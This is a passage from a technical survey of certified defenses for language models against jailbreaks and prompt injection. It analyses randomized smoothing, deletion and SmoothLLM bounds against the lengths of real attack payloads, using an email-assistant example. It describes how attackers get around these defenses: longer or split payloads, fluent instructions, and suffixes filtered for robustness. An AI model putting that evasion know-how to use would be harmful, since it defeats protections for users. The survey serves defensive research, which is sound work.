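A threshold of 46 in a million is much closer to erase-and-check, where one alarm is enough, than to a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues prove how much a majority vote would cost their method. Suppose the procedure erases up to $d$ tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags most of the resulting versions. A suffix of length $|\alpha|$ is still partly present in every version that erases fewer than $|\alpha|$ tokens, and in the worst case the filter passes all of these. Once they make up half the versions, nothing guarantees the outcome of the vote. The longest suffix that anyone could certify in this way is therefore at most

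$$\min\left(s-1,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{d}{2} \right\rfloor\right),$$

where $s$ is the number of versions of the clean request that the filter flags. The limit $s-1$ can be the tighter of the two, because a request that has lost its last few words often no longer looks harmful.

A low threshold makes a "harmful" verdict hard for an attacker to remove but easy to trigger by mistake. A smoothed mail assistant with the same rule would hold back an action whenever as few as 46 in a million noisy copies of the email led the model to hold it back. That would stop many attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from replying to an address given in the email whenever the noise garbled the address.

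### Why random defenses look strong under attack

The attack by Chen and colleagues that random defenses seemed to withstand searches by changing a 20-token suffix one token at a time, with full access to the defended system. The refusal rate for attacked requests was 0% on all three models tested with three defenses that don't use randomness (a filter for improbable text and two that add safety reminders or examples to the prompt). It was at most 2% with a fourth, which adds a trained protective prefix. The rate was 80–88% with random masking or replacement followed by a model that repairs the damaged text, and 62–68% with SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters.

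Random noise can keep this kind of search from finding a weakness. The search keeps a new token if it brings the model closer to complying, but the same suffix scores differently on every run because the noise affects different tokens. That variation can hide the gain from one better token. To detect the gain, the attacker would have to average many runs for each of up to 512 candidates at every step.

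An experiment on a defense without randomness shows how easily this kind of search fails. Chen and colleagues let the suffix split into slightly different tokens in the final test than during the search, which can happen when an attacker joins the pieces of a prompt carelessly. The success rate of a 100-step attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 88.0% to 9.3%, with no change to the defense. Anyone who saw only the second figure would have judged the defense about 90% robust, better than any of the random ones. Refusal rates of 62–88% are therefore weak evidence of safety. The certificates are too small to settle the question, because with this amount of noise they cover at most seven changed tokens and the suffix has 20.

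### Deleting tokens to cover insertions

A prompt injection adds text, so a useful certificate has to cover insertions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains such a certificate by deleting each token independently with probability $p$. The base model then classifies the remaining tokens, kept in their original order.

The proof for insertions is short. Suppose the attacker inserts $n$ tokens anywhere in a document, together or scattered. The noise deletes all $n$ with probability $p^n$. When it does, what remains is a random deletion of the original document, with the same probabilities as if the attacker had never touched it, so the base model is right with probability $p_A$. In every other case, the proof assumes that the model is wrong. Hence

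$$p_{adv} \ge p^n\, p_A .$$

With a threshold of 1/2, the certificate holds for every whole number $n$ up to

$$\frac{\log(0.5/p_A)}{\log p}.$$

At a deletion rate of 90% and a clean score of 0.95, this gives six inserted tokens.

For an attacker who may insert, delete and replace tokens in any combination, up to $r$ edits in total, Huang and colleagues prove

$$p_{adv} \ge p_A - 1 + p^r .$$

The bound for deletion is the masking bound with the deletion rate in place of $\beta$, and it gives a radius of five in the same example. The knapsack calculation is impractical here because many different deletions can leave the same text. The proof instead uses the two documents' longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order. The resulting bound is looser than the best possible one.

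The paper's table of radii is easy to misread because it counts edits from the attacked text back to the clean one. An attacker's insertions therefore belong in the row marked "del", since deleting them restores the original. The row marked "ins" is for an attacker who removes tokens, and its formula is

$$\frac{\log\big((1-p_A)/0.5\big)}{\log p}.$$

In the example above, this row gives 21 tokens instead of six. A defender who used it for injected text would claim more than three times the protection the proof provides.

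Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware, treating each program as a sequence of bytes. On the Sleipnir2 dataset, the unprotected detector was 98.9% accurate. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy fell only to 96.5%, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. Deleting 99.9% raised the median radius to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%.

These radii depend almost entirely on the deletion rate $p$. Even with a perfect clean score, the radius cannot exceed $\log 0.5/\log p$, which is 138 bytes at 99.5% deletion and 692 at 99.9%, so the median program's radius was already close to the maximum. The method works on malware because programs are long and detectors can recognize them from scattered fragments. After 99.5% deletion, a 250-kilobyte file still has about 1,250 bytes, while the 400-token email would have two tokens.

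### Deletion certificates for ordinary text

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extended the method to classifiers with more than two labels and applied it to text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a medium-sized language model, on randomly shortened texts from five collections: news topics (AG-News), film reviews (IMDB), spam (Spam-assassin) and two sets of unreliable news (LUN and SatNews). They estimated each radius from 4,000 copies at 95% confidence, counting edits in whole words. The table gives the deletion rate they chose for each collection. The columns for words left and highest possible radius are calculated from the average length and the formula.

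| Collection | Average words | Deletion rate | Words left | Median radius | Highest possible radius | Accuracy (without smoothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 8 | 2 | 3 | 93.3% (94.8%) |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 23 | 2 | 6 | 88.3% (93.5%) |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 23 | 6 | 6 | 97.8% (98.0%) |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 27 | 6 | 6 | 98.3% (99.2%) |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 19 | 8 | 13 | 92.1% (94.2%) |

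Film reviews and spam messages are about equally long, but their certified radii differ by a factor of three, probably because a spam message is recognizable from almost any 23 of its words, while the verdict on a film may depend on one "not". An email with a short injected instruction resembles the film review in this respect. Random deletion usually destroys the instruction along with most of the email, so a detector can no longer find it. Deletion helps if the assistant only has to behave as it would have without the instruction, but the assistant must still do its job with a tenth of the message.

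RanMASK, the closest earlier method, masks words and covers only replacements. CERT-ED also covers insertions and deletions, and its median radius matched or exceeded RanMASK's on all five collections. It was more accurate on the four with longer texts and ran about three times as fast. Across ten kinds of attack on each collection, CERT-ED was more robust in 38 of 50 comparisons, but results were mixed for attacks that insert or delete words. Text-CRS nominally covers insertions and deletions too, but Huang and colleagues found that its radius in edits is zero for any text longer than two words.

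One fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. A rate that leaves 23 words of a typical review leaves 100 words of a long one, where the classifier could do with fewer, and the long review gets a smaller radius than it could have. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the rate rise with length. For a text of $|x|$ tokens the rate is

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{lb},\ 1-\frac{k}{|x|}\right),$$

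where $p_{lb}$ is a minimum rate and $k$ is the number of tokens the procedure aims to keep. With $k = 23$, a 1,000-word review would lose 97.7% of its words.

A deletion rate that rises with the length of the text complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts words also raises the rate. The noisy copies of the clean and attacked texts then have different typical lengths, and the simple argument about $p^n$ no longer applies directly. Huang and colleagues solve another knapsack problem, grouping copies by how many tokens they keep. They then check every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements within the budget and stop at the first radius where the verdict might change.

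AdaptDel tests two versions of its method on film reviews, spam, LUN and Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. The second version, AdaptDel+, also tunes the number of kept words separately for texts of different lengths. Averaged across the four collections, the mean certified radius rose by more than 50% over earlier methods, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The abstract also reports an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that the median certificate covers, but that number grows very quickly with the radius. In the CERT-ED results for spam, six edits already cover more than $10^{38}$ texts, a factor of over a million for each edit, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to roughly five more edits.

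### Training the base model on masked prompts

These radii all depend on a high clean score, which a model trained only on complete sentences rarely achieves on fragments. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* describes a way to train a chat model to score well on fragments, using Llama-3-8B. The method, stratified randomized ablation, hides a random part of the user's tokens and leaves the operator's instructions and the chat formatting intact. It blocks the model's attention to the hidden tokens instead of deleting them, so the other tokens keep their positions. Fine-tuning on these partly hidden prompts then teaches the model to recognize harmful requests from the visible tokens.

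With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of a standard suffix attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The paper also reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens at this setting, but that figure does not follow from the paper's proof.

The proof considers $N$ tokens, of which $k$ stay visible and the attacker changes $r$. The chance that none of the changed tokens is visible is

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

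An attack can lower the winning verdict's share of the votes by up to $1-\rho$ and raise the other verdict's share by the same amount. The winner's lead must therefore exceed $2(1-\rho)$, as the proof derives. However, the theorem and the algorithm that computes the radii require only a lead above $1-2\rho$. With two possible verdicts, this weaker condition guarantees only that the original verdict keeps some votes, not that it keeps a majority.

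If the attacker changes one token and 70% are visible, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the paper's proof requires a lead above 1.4, but a lead can never exceed 1. The proof therefore certifies nothing in any setting that shows half the tokens or more. It certifies at most one changed token when 30% are visible and at most six when 10% are visible, whereas the paper reports median radii of 21 and 28 for these settings. The weaker condition cannot produce an average of 14.6 either, because with the paper's 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence it allows at most seven changes when 70% of the tokens are visible.

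The model is less accurate in the sparse settings that the proof supports. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was 34.2% with 10% of the tokens visible and 68.3% with 90% visible.

### Joint certificates for text and images

An attacker may be able to change an image and the text beside it at the same time. Separate certificates for the image and the text do not guarantee robustness when both change. Suppose the smoothed score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If the worst change to the image lowers the score by 0.3 and the worst change to the text also lowers it by 0.3, the verdict stays the same under either change alone, but both together could lower the score to 0.3, which is below the threshold.

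Delattre and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, derive a joint certificate by adding Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replacing tokens in the text. As in the knapsack calculation, they sort noisy copies by how much likelier the attack makes them. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, this ratio is the ratio for the text, $\gamma_1$, multiplied by the ratio for the image. Text alone produces groups of copies with exactly equal ratios, which is why the knapsack solution may need a fraction of an item. The image noise spreads these groups out, so a single cutoff $t$ separates the copies that the worst model gets right from the rest. For an image change of size $r$, the copies below the cutoff have a total weight of

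$$F(t;r)=\sum_{z_1} p(z_1\mid x_1)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{r}\,\log\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)}\right),$$

where $x_1$ is the text and $z_1$ a noisy copy of it. A computer finds the one value of $t$ for which $F$ equals the clean score. Putting the attacked text's probabilities into the same sum, and subtracting $r/\sigma$ inside each $\Phi$, then gives the score under attack.

Delattre and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images with text. They selected 400 hateful memes whose image and text each pass the filter alone but are unsafe together. They report averages for 100 of these, all with a nontrivial certificate from at least one method. Against text added at the end, the joint method certified an average of 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for a method that protects only the text. Its average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could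 also add one token, compared with 3.99 for a method that protects only the image. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average budget fell to 0.33 tokens, so for most memes the method could not certify even one replaced token.

With five or more added tokens, hardly any certificates remained, even when the image was almost unchanged. This is partly because the team used only 10,000 noisy copies per input, so the estimated clean score could not exceed about 0.9995. The threshold was the same low one that Chen and colleagues used. With these values and a quarter of the tokens replaced, the masking formula allows at most five changes.

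The team also attacked the smoothed filter directly. An attack at the certified budget raised the average share of "safe" verdicts to 74%, and one with four more tokens raised it to 90%. Neither attack broke the defense, because the filter reports "unsafe" until about 99.995% of the verdicts are "safe". The full calculation takes about 500 seconds per input on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, nearly all of it spent running the filter on noisy copies.

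## SmoothLLM and certificates that assume the attack is fragile

Certificates from masking and deletion assume only a limit on how much the attacker may change. SmoothLLM puts no limit on the text an attacker adds, but its guarantee holds only if that text stops working once a few of its characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a defense against jailbreaks, particularly those that append an optimized string to a harmful request.

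### A vote over noisy copies

SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes a fraction $q$ of the characters in each. A "swap" replaces characters at scattered positions with random ones, a "patch" replaces one unbroken run, and an "insert" adds random characters after existing ones. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer from the majority group, treating a tie as a harmless majority.

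SmoothLLM exploits a weakness of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix token by token. The suffix usually looks like gibberish and depends on its exact characters. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests against Vicuna and about half against Llama 2. Using two copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters swapped, cut these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. With more than six copies, both fell below 1%.

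PAIR, which uses a language model to keep rewriting the request in fluent English until the target complies, remained more effective. With ten copies of the prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each, its success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. The drop was larger on GPT-3.5, from 76% to 12%.

The noise also damages ordinary prompts. With 5% of the characters swapped and 20 copies, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 66.1%. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz with four options per question, it fell from 33.1% to 23.2%, which is no better than guessing. The typos would probably affect a current model less, whether they were in a user's text or an attacker's.

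### The k-unstable assumption

Robey and colleagues consider a suffix $S$ that jailbreaks the model when combined with a harmful request. They call $S$ $k$-unstable if a changed version of it fails exactly when it differs from $S$ in at least $k$ characters. With $k=5$, the suffix still works after any four characters are changed but fails after any five are.

Suppose the prompt has $n$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the suffix, and each copy swaps $M=\lfloor qn\rfloor$ of them for random characters from an alphabet of size $v$. Under the assumption, a copy is harmless if at least $k$ suffix characters change, which happens with probability

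$$\alpha=\sum_{i\ge k}h_i\,r_i,\qquad h_i=\binom{s}{i}\binom{n-s}{M-i}\Big/\binom{n}{M},\qquad r_i=\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}\frac{(v-1)^{\ell}}{v^{i}}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the probability that exactly $i$ of the $M$ positions fall inside the suffix. (The original paper prints $\binom{M}{i}$ where the count requires $\binom{s}{i}$.) The factor $r_i$ is the probability that at least $k$ of those $i$ characters really change, since a random replacement matches the original one time in $v$. The defense succeeds if at least half of the $N$ copies are harmless, so the defense success probability is

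$$\mathrm{DSP}=1-\sum_{0\le t<N/2}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

This is the probability of at least $N/2$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the number of copies grows. The derivation also assumes that changes to the request never affect the outcome, although SmoothLLM alters the request's characters too.

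### A condition on the attack instead of a budget

A certified radius covers every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and every number in its calculation comes from the defender's own system.

SmoothLLM is guaranteed to succeed with the stated probability only if the suffix is $k$-unstable. The number $k$ is a property of the attack, so the attacker determines it by choosing the suffix. A defender who receives a prompt does not know whether it contains a suffix, where the suffix begins or how many changes it can survive. If the suffix is not $k$-unstable, SmoothLLM may still stop it, but the theorem gives no probability of success. Pratap and colleagues describe the certificate as "silent" in that case.

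SmoothLLM's copies cannot supply a radius instead, because they are too few and the noise is too light. Under the confidence bound that Pratap and colleagues use, a unanimous vote establishes a true majority share above one half only with at least six copies, and ten unanimous copies establish a share of at least 0.69. But at $q=0.10$, the worst-case argument used for masking allows a single changed character to lower that share by about 0.9, so the certified radius is zero and the guarantee depends entirely on the assumption about the suffix.

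### How fragile the attacks are

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption. They started from 500 malicious prompts, generated GCG and PAIR attacks against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often the attacks still worked as more characters changed. If the attacks were $k$-unstable, success would drop to zero at some number of changes. Instead it declined gradually and leveled off above zero, following the curve

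$$\mathrm{ASR}(i)\approx a\,e^{-bi}+c,$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}(i)$ is the attack success rate after $i$ changes and $c$ is the floor. An exponential makes sense if an attack depends on a few critical characters and each random change has the same chance of hitting one.

For GCG against Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted values were $a=0.292$, $b=0.376$ and $c=0.013$. Patches gave a slower decline and a higher floor, with $b=0.112$ and $c=0.043$, because a contiguous run of changes can miss the critical characters. PAIR generally declined more slowly than GCG and leveled off higher, because its prompts work through their meaning.

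The original formula overstates the protection because it counts every copy with $k$ or more changes as harmless, and some of those copies still jailbreak the model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call this assumption "overly conservative", which would mean it understates the protection.

Their replacement allows for such copies. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if, once at least $k$ of its characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that a copy is harmless then satisfies

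$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i\ge k}h_i,$$

with $h_i$ as above, and the formula for the vote stays the same. (This version treats every selected character as changed, which makes little difference with an alphabet of 100.) *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) had already used an instability assumption with an error probability, for injections carried by a patch of an image.

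### The example worked through

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, an organization wants a defense success probability of at least 95% for Llama 2 against GCG and accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$. The fitted curve falls to 0.05 at 5.49 changes, so $k=6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and $q=0.10$, so SmoothLLM swaps 24 characters in each copy.

On average, ten of the 24 swaps land in the suffix, and the probability that at least six do is 0.978, so $\alpha\ge0.95\times0.978\approx0.929$. With ten copies, the defense success probability is at least 0.99998. The paper states that ten copies are typically sufficient, which is correct, but the formula requires only two. One copy gives 0.929, just below the target, while two give $1-0.071^2\approx0.995$ because the attack must succeed on both. The paper's chart for this example uses $k=8$ instead of 6, and even then two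 copies give about 0.97.

These figures are probably too optimistic. Robey and colleagues tested nearly the same configuration (GCG against Llama 2, with 10% swaps and two copies), and 3.1% of the attacks succeeded. Their prompts were shorter, averaging 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. For those lengths, the formula with $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate, about a fifth of what they measured.

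One likely reason is that the definition concerns a single suffix, while the fitted curve averages over many. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix works on 5% of its noisy copies, and then a vote stops nearly every suffix. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 works on every copy and the rest work on none. Voting can't stop that one suffix, so the defense stops only 95% of suffixes however many copies it uses. The real data probably lie somewhere in between.

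The average also seems to include suffixes that never worked, because the fitted curve gives a success rate of only 31% with no characters changed. If that rate is accurate, about 14% of the working suffixes would survive six changes, compared with 4.4% of the whole set.

### Attacks outside the fitted data

A better estimate of $\varepsilon$ would still describe only the attacks in the sample. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their parameters must be refitted for each combination of model and attack. A defender can refit the curve only for attacks that already exist, so an attacker can use a new one. Attackers can also run SmoothLLM themselves, generate many suffixes and keep the ones that survive. If one suffix in 20 survives, finding one takes about 20 attempts.

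Robey and colleagues tried to attack SmoothLLM directly by optimizing GCG suffixes against an approximation of it, but the suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is weak evidence of robustness because random noise obstructs this kind of search even when a successful attack exists, as Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest.

*Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for prompts by meaning rather than by particular keywords. It succeeded 92% of the time without a defense and 96–100% against the three versions of SmoothLLM. In the same test, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from 76% to between 48% and 62%. A defender who had fitted a curve to PAIR would have expected the newer attack to weaken as well.

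The paper suggests that success rose because garbled prompts fall outside the model's safety training. Voting may also have contributed, because it makes the more common outcome even more likely. If an attack works on 70% of noisy copies, it succeeds on a majority of ten copies 85% of the time.

### A fluent instruction in an email

For the mail assistant, the judge would mark a run as harmful if the assistant forwards the invoices. At about four characters per token, the 460-token email has 1,840 characters and the 60-token payload has 240. With $q=0.10$, each copy changes 184 characters, about 24 of them in the payload. At least half of the copies reach the threshold only if $k$ is at most about 24. The certificate is therefore useful only if changing a tenth of the payload's characters always stops the assistant from following it.

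A fluent instruction can survive character changes. "Plesse forwarx the Marcq invoices" is still easy to follow. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested much denser noise by inserting an invisible character after every character of school-level math problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and Llama models could hardly read the text. Insertion keeps every original letter while swaps destroy some, so the results do not carry over exactly, but they suggest that stronger models are harder to protect by perturbing characters.

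More noise would eventually make the payload unreadable, but it would damage the rest of the email equally. Because the payload and the sender's 400 tokens are both ordinary English, noise that hides the instruction also hides the message the user wants summarized. A GCG suffix, by contrast, stops working long before the request next to it becomes unreadable.

One part of the payload, the email address, is brittle. A 20-character address stays intact in only about 12% of copies, so most of the forwarded invoices would go to an address that does not exist. But an attacker who sent the email can ask the assistant to reply with the invoices attached, without including an address.

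No useful $k$ exists for such a payload. A $k$ close to 240 would satisfy the definition, but no usable amount of noise changes that many characters. At $k=24$, $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1, and the lower bound on $\alpha$ would be close to zero. Consistent with this, Pratap and colleagues found that fluent jailbreaks succeeded on average 15.2% of the time with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without it.

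### Optimized strings inside documents

Voting can still help when an injection depends on a string of optimized gibberish. Zhan and colleagues adapted GCG to add such a string to the attacker's instruction and optimize it so that the agent was more likely to carry out the instruction. Small changes usually break these strings. In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), removing or replacing a single token disabled more than 70% of successful gibberish prompts, and changing two or more disabled over 90%. A 20-token string has about 80 characters and would lose about eight in each copy at $q=0.10$, so it would rarely survive in a majority of the copies.

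The plain instruction beside the optimized string survives the perturbation. Voting therefore reduces the attack's success rate to roughly what it would be without the string, which may still be high if the assistant tends to follow plain injected instructions.

Some optimized strings are not fragile. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies short strings that make a search system select a malicious document for the model to read. Randomly masking tokens had a negligible effect on these strings, partly because as few as five tokens are enough to get the document selected. The test covered only the search step, not what the model did with the document afterward.

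An assistant that uses voting must also delay every tool call until all copies have finished, because the attack succeeds if even one copy forwards the invoices. It then has to answer from a noisy copy, in which a date or an invoice amount may be wrong. Robey and colleagues recover the lost accuracy on ordinary prompts with a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote comes out harmless. For an email, this variant would give the assistant the gibberish string intact, right after the vote showed that it fails on most noisy copies.

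## Certified budgets compared with the length of real injections

A certificate with a token budget protects the mail assistant only if the whole payload fits inside the budget. Most budgets that researchers have certified for ordinary text are below ten tokens. Published payloads range from three tokens to about a hundred, and those that make an agent take a specific action are usually much longer than ten tokens.

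### How long published payloads are

The payload lengths below are hand counts that approximate token counts from o200k_base, the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each common word, punctuation mark and template blank counts as one token. Most of these counts are probably off by a few tokens.

Liu and colleagues give five versions of the résumé attack, ranging from three to 14 tokens. The longest needs more tokens than the shortest because it begins with a false statement that the original task is finished, followed by an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The payloads can be this short because the attacker only wants the model to print one word.

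The injected tasks in the main benchmark of Liu and colleagues, such as correcting grammar or detecting spam, need more explanation. The seven injected instructions have a median length of 19 tokens. The strongest attack adds about 12 tokens before the instruction and must also supply the text that the injected task works on. The attack became reliably effective once that text was longer than about 30 tokens. A typical payload therefore has about 60 tokens, the same as the one in the 460-token email.

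Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, compared four attack templates on GPT-4o. With the paper's sample goal filled in (mailing a security code to an outside address), the templates are about 21, 27, 33 and 90 tokens long. The 33-token template comes from the earlier InjecAgent benchmark. The three short templates succeeded between 3.7% and 5.7% of the time, and the long one 57.7% of the time. The long template is a polite note in the user's name that promises the model can return to its original task afterward. Its tone may matter more than its length, but it is the template a defender most needs to stop.

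For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) collected 208,095 distinct attack prompts from 839 participants in a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. They chose email because attackers can use it against real products, citing CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. To win, an entry had to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. One successful entry, printed in full in the paper, reads like a note from a hurried colleague and is about 80 words (100 tokens) long.

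Injections on live web pages are shorter. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. The ten most widespread templates have a median length of about ten tokens. Many come from site owners who want to frustrate automated scrapers, for instance by telling them to output random numbers. The longest of the ten, at about 40 tokens, is an instruction to treat the page as the only authority on its topic and to cite it.

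The table lists certified budgets in the middle column and payload lengths on the right, roughly from short to long.

| What the figure describes | Certified budget | Payload length (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking or replacement anywhere in a harmful request (Chen and colleagues) | mean 1.0–2.0 tokens | |
| SmoothLLM's character noise on the same requests (Chen and colleagues) | mean 2.3–3.8 characters | |
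| Masking or replacement in a padded region at the end (Chen and colleagues) | mean 6.4–6.6 tokens | |
| Random deletion on five text collections (CERT-ED) | median 2–8 words | |
| Five versions of the résumé attack (Liu and colleagues) | | median 7 tokens (3–14) |
| Ten most widespread web templates (Khodayari and colleagues) | | median about 10 tokens (6–40) |
| Erase-and-check, one inserted block | up to 12 or 30 tokens, depending on the filter | |
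| Four agent attack templates with a sample goal (Debenedetti and colleagues) | | median 30 tokens (21–90) |
| Seven benchmark instructions in the strongest attack, without the text they work on (Liu and colleagues) | | median 31 tokens (27–55) |
| One successful contest email (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | | about 100 tokens |

The budgets from Chen and colleagues all depend on the threshold of 46 alarms per million copies. They treat SmoothLLM as ordinary randomized smoothing, without assuming that attacks are fragile, and the resulting budget is shorter than many English words.

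Erase-and-check has a large enough budget for several of these payloads, but its theorem provides no guarantee when the text left after deletion is a clean email. Random deletion can protect the assistant's behavior on a clean email, but its usefulness against a real payload depends on how much text it would have to delete.

### The deletion rate for a given payload

If the attacker inserts $n$ tokens and the noise deletes each token with probability $p$, the guaranteed score is $p^n$ times the clean score. With a perfect clean score and a threshold $\tau$, the certificate therefore requires

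$$p \ge \tau^{1/n}.$$

The next table applies this to the email, whose sender wrote 400 tokens.

| Payload | Deletion rate at threshold 1/2 | Email tokens left | Deletion rate at threshold 0.1 | Email tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 96.6% | 13.6 | 89.1% | 43.5 |
| 60 tokens | 98.9% | 4.6 | 96.2% | 15.1 |
| 200 tokens | 99.7% | 1.4 | 98.9% | 4.6 |

At threshold 1/2, the number of tokens left is close to $277/n$, so doubling the payload halves what the assistant can read.

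A high clean score is easy to reach if the property is that the assistant sends no mail. An assistant that sees five scattered words has little reason to send anything, but it also cannot summarize the message as the user asked.

The proof is very cautious, because at a deletion rate of 98.9% it relies only on the half of the copies that contain no payload tokens. The other copies usually contain one or two, which would rarely be enough to convey an order to forward invoices. If a defender could assume that the assistant never obeys a payload with fewer than five surviving tokens, a deletion rate of 92.5% would be enough, and about 30 of the email's tokens would remain. That is still too few for a summary, and the defender would be relying on an assumption about the attack, as SmoothLLM does. The assumption is also doubtful for simple orders, since the shortest résumé payload has only three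 tokens and an attacker could repeat it 20 times.

Longer documents keep more tokens at the same deletion rate. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, note that earlier injection benchmarks mostly used texts of 100 to 300 words, and they built one whose texts average 4,032 words, or roughly 5,400 tokens. About 62 of those tokens would survive 98.9% deletion. That might be enough to recognize the topic, but the answer to each question appears in a single sentence, and the researchers told the model that wrote the surrounding text not to mention it. A two-token name would survive whole in about one in 7,600 copies. Extra length helps only when the task depends on something spread throughout the document, as spam detection often does.

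### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold reduces the noise a certificate needs, but makes the assistant block more legitimate actions, because hesitation on a smaller share of copies is enough to hold back a message.

If the user asks the assistant to forward the email to a colleague, and the assistant hesitates on 20% of the copies because the remaining text looks scrambled, the system sends the email at a threshold of 1/2 but blocks it at 0.1. Hesitation on 10% of the copies seems quite likely when only 15 of the email's tokens are visible.

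At the threshold Chen and colleagues used for their detectors, a 60-token payload would require a deletion rate of only 84.7%, which leaves about 61 of the email's tokens. At that threshold, however, almost any sign of an injection would be enough to block a legitimate message.

An attacker can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold by writing a longer payload. For a fixed deletion rate, lowering the threshold from 1/2 to 0.1 multiplies the certified payload length by $\log 0.1/\log 0.5$, or about 3.3. The rate that covers 60 tokens at threshold 1/2 therefore covers about 200 at threshold 0.1, and an attacker can escape the certificate by lengthening the payload to just over 200 tokens. The extra false alarms from the lower threshold would affect every user.

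### Documents that the attacker writes from start to finish

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker adds text to a clean 400-token email. In the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, the attacker wrote both the subject and the body, so removing the attacker's text leaves nothing. The printed entry mentions an angry boss and promises pizza and beer, and all of its text supports the request.

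A defender could use an empty email as the anchor and count every token as an insertion. For an email of $N$ tokens and a threshold of 1/2, the deletion rate must be at least $0.5^{1/N}$. The average number of tokens left is then

$$N\left(1-0.5^{1/N}\right) \approx \ln 2 \approx 0.69,$$

whatever the length of the email. Half the copies are completely empty. The certificate is valid, but it holds because the assistant has read almost none of the message. A threshold of 0.1 raises the average to about 2.3 tokens, and the threshold of 46 in a million raises it to about ten.

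A system can also compute a certificate around the email it receives. If the certified radius is large enough to reach the clean version, the assistant must make the same decision on both versions. This works even though the defender never sees the clean version, but it does not help when no clean version exists.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because their designers usually insert an attack into ordinary data. On the web, the person who plants an instruction often controls the whole page. Among the 12,075 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 80.6% were in content from the site's operator. Another 17.6% were in material from outside contributors, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts by users.

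Many of the operators added one line to an otherwise normal page, so a clean version of the page is easy to imagine. A budget of a few tokens fits these injections, but operators could write longer ones.

### Payloads in several pieces

An attacker who controls one or more whole documents can also spread the payload out. Contestants in *LLMail-Inject* sometimes put the injection in the subject line and kept the body close to a normal email. Against some defenses, they had to combine a fake earlier email with a separate block of instructions. The sample attack code in Debenedetti and colleagues' paper inserts the payload at every available position in the tool results that the user's task requires. The attacks succeeded most often in the simulated Slack workspace (92% of the time), which the researchers suggest is because attackers there control a large share of what the tools return.

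Exhaustive checking quickly becomes impractical as the number of blocks grows. Erase-and-check must try 25,830 deletions to cover one block of up to 60 tokens in the 460-token email. For two such blocks, it must try about 330 million pairs of deletions, and for three, nearly three trillion combinations.

With random deletion, every injected token counts against the budget, no matter how many pieces the injection is split into. Three copies of the 60-token payload total 180 tokens and require a deletion rate of 99.6%, which leaves an average of 1.5 tokens of the sender's original text.

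### Padding

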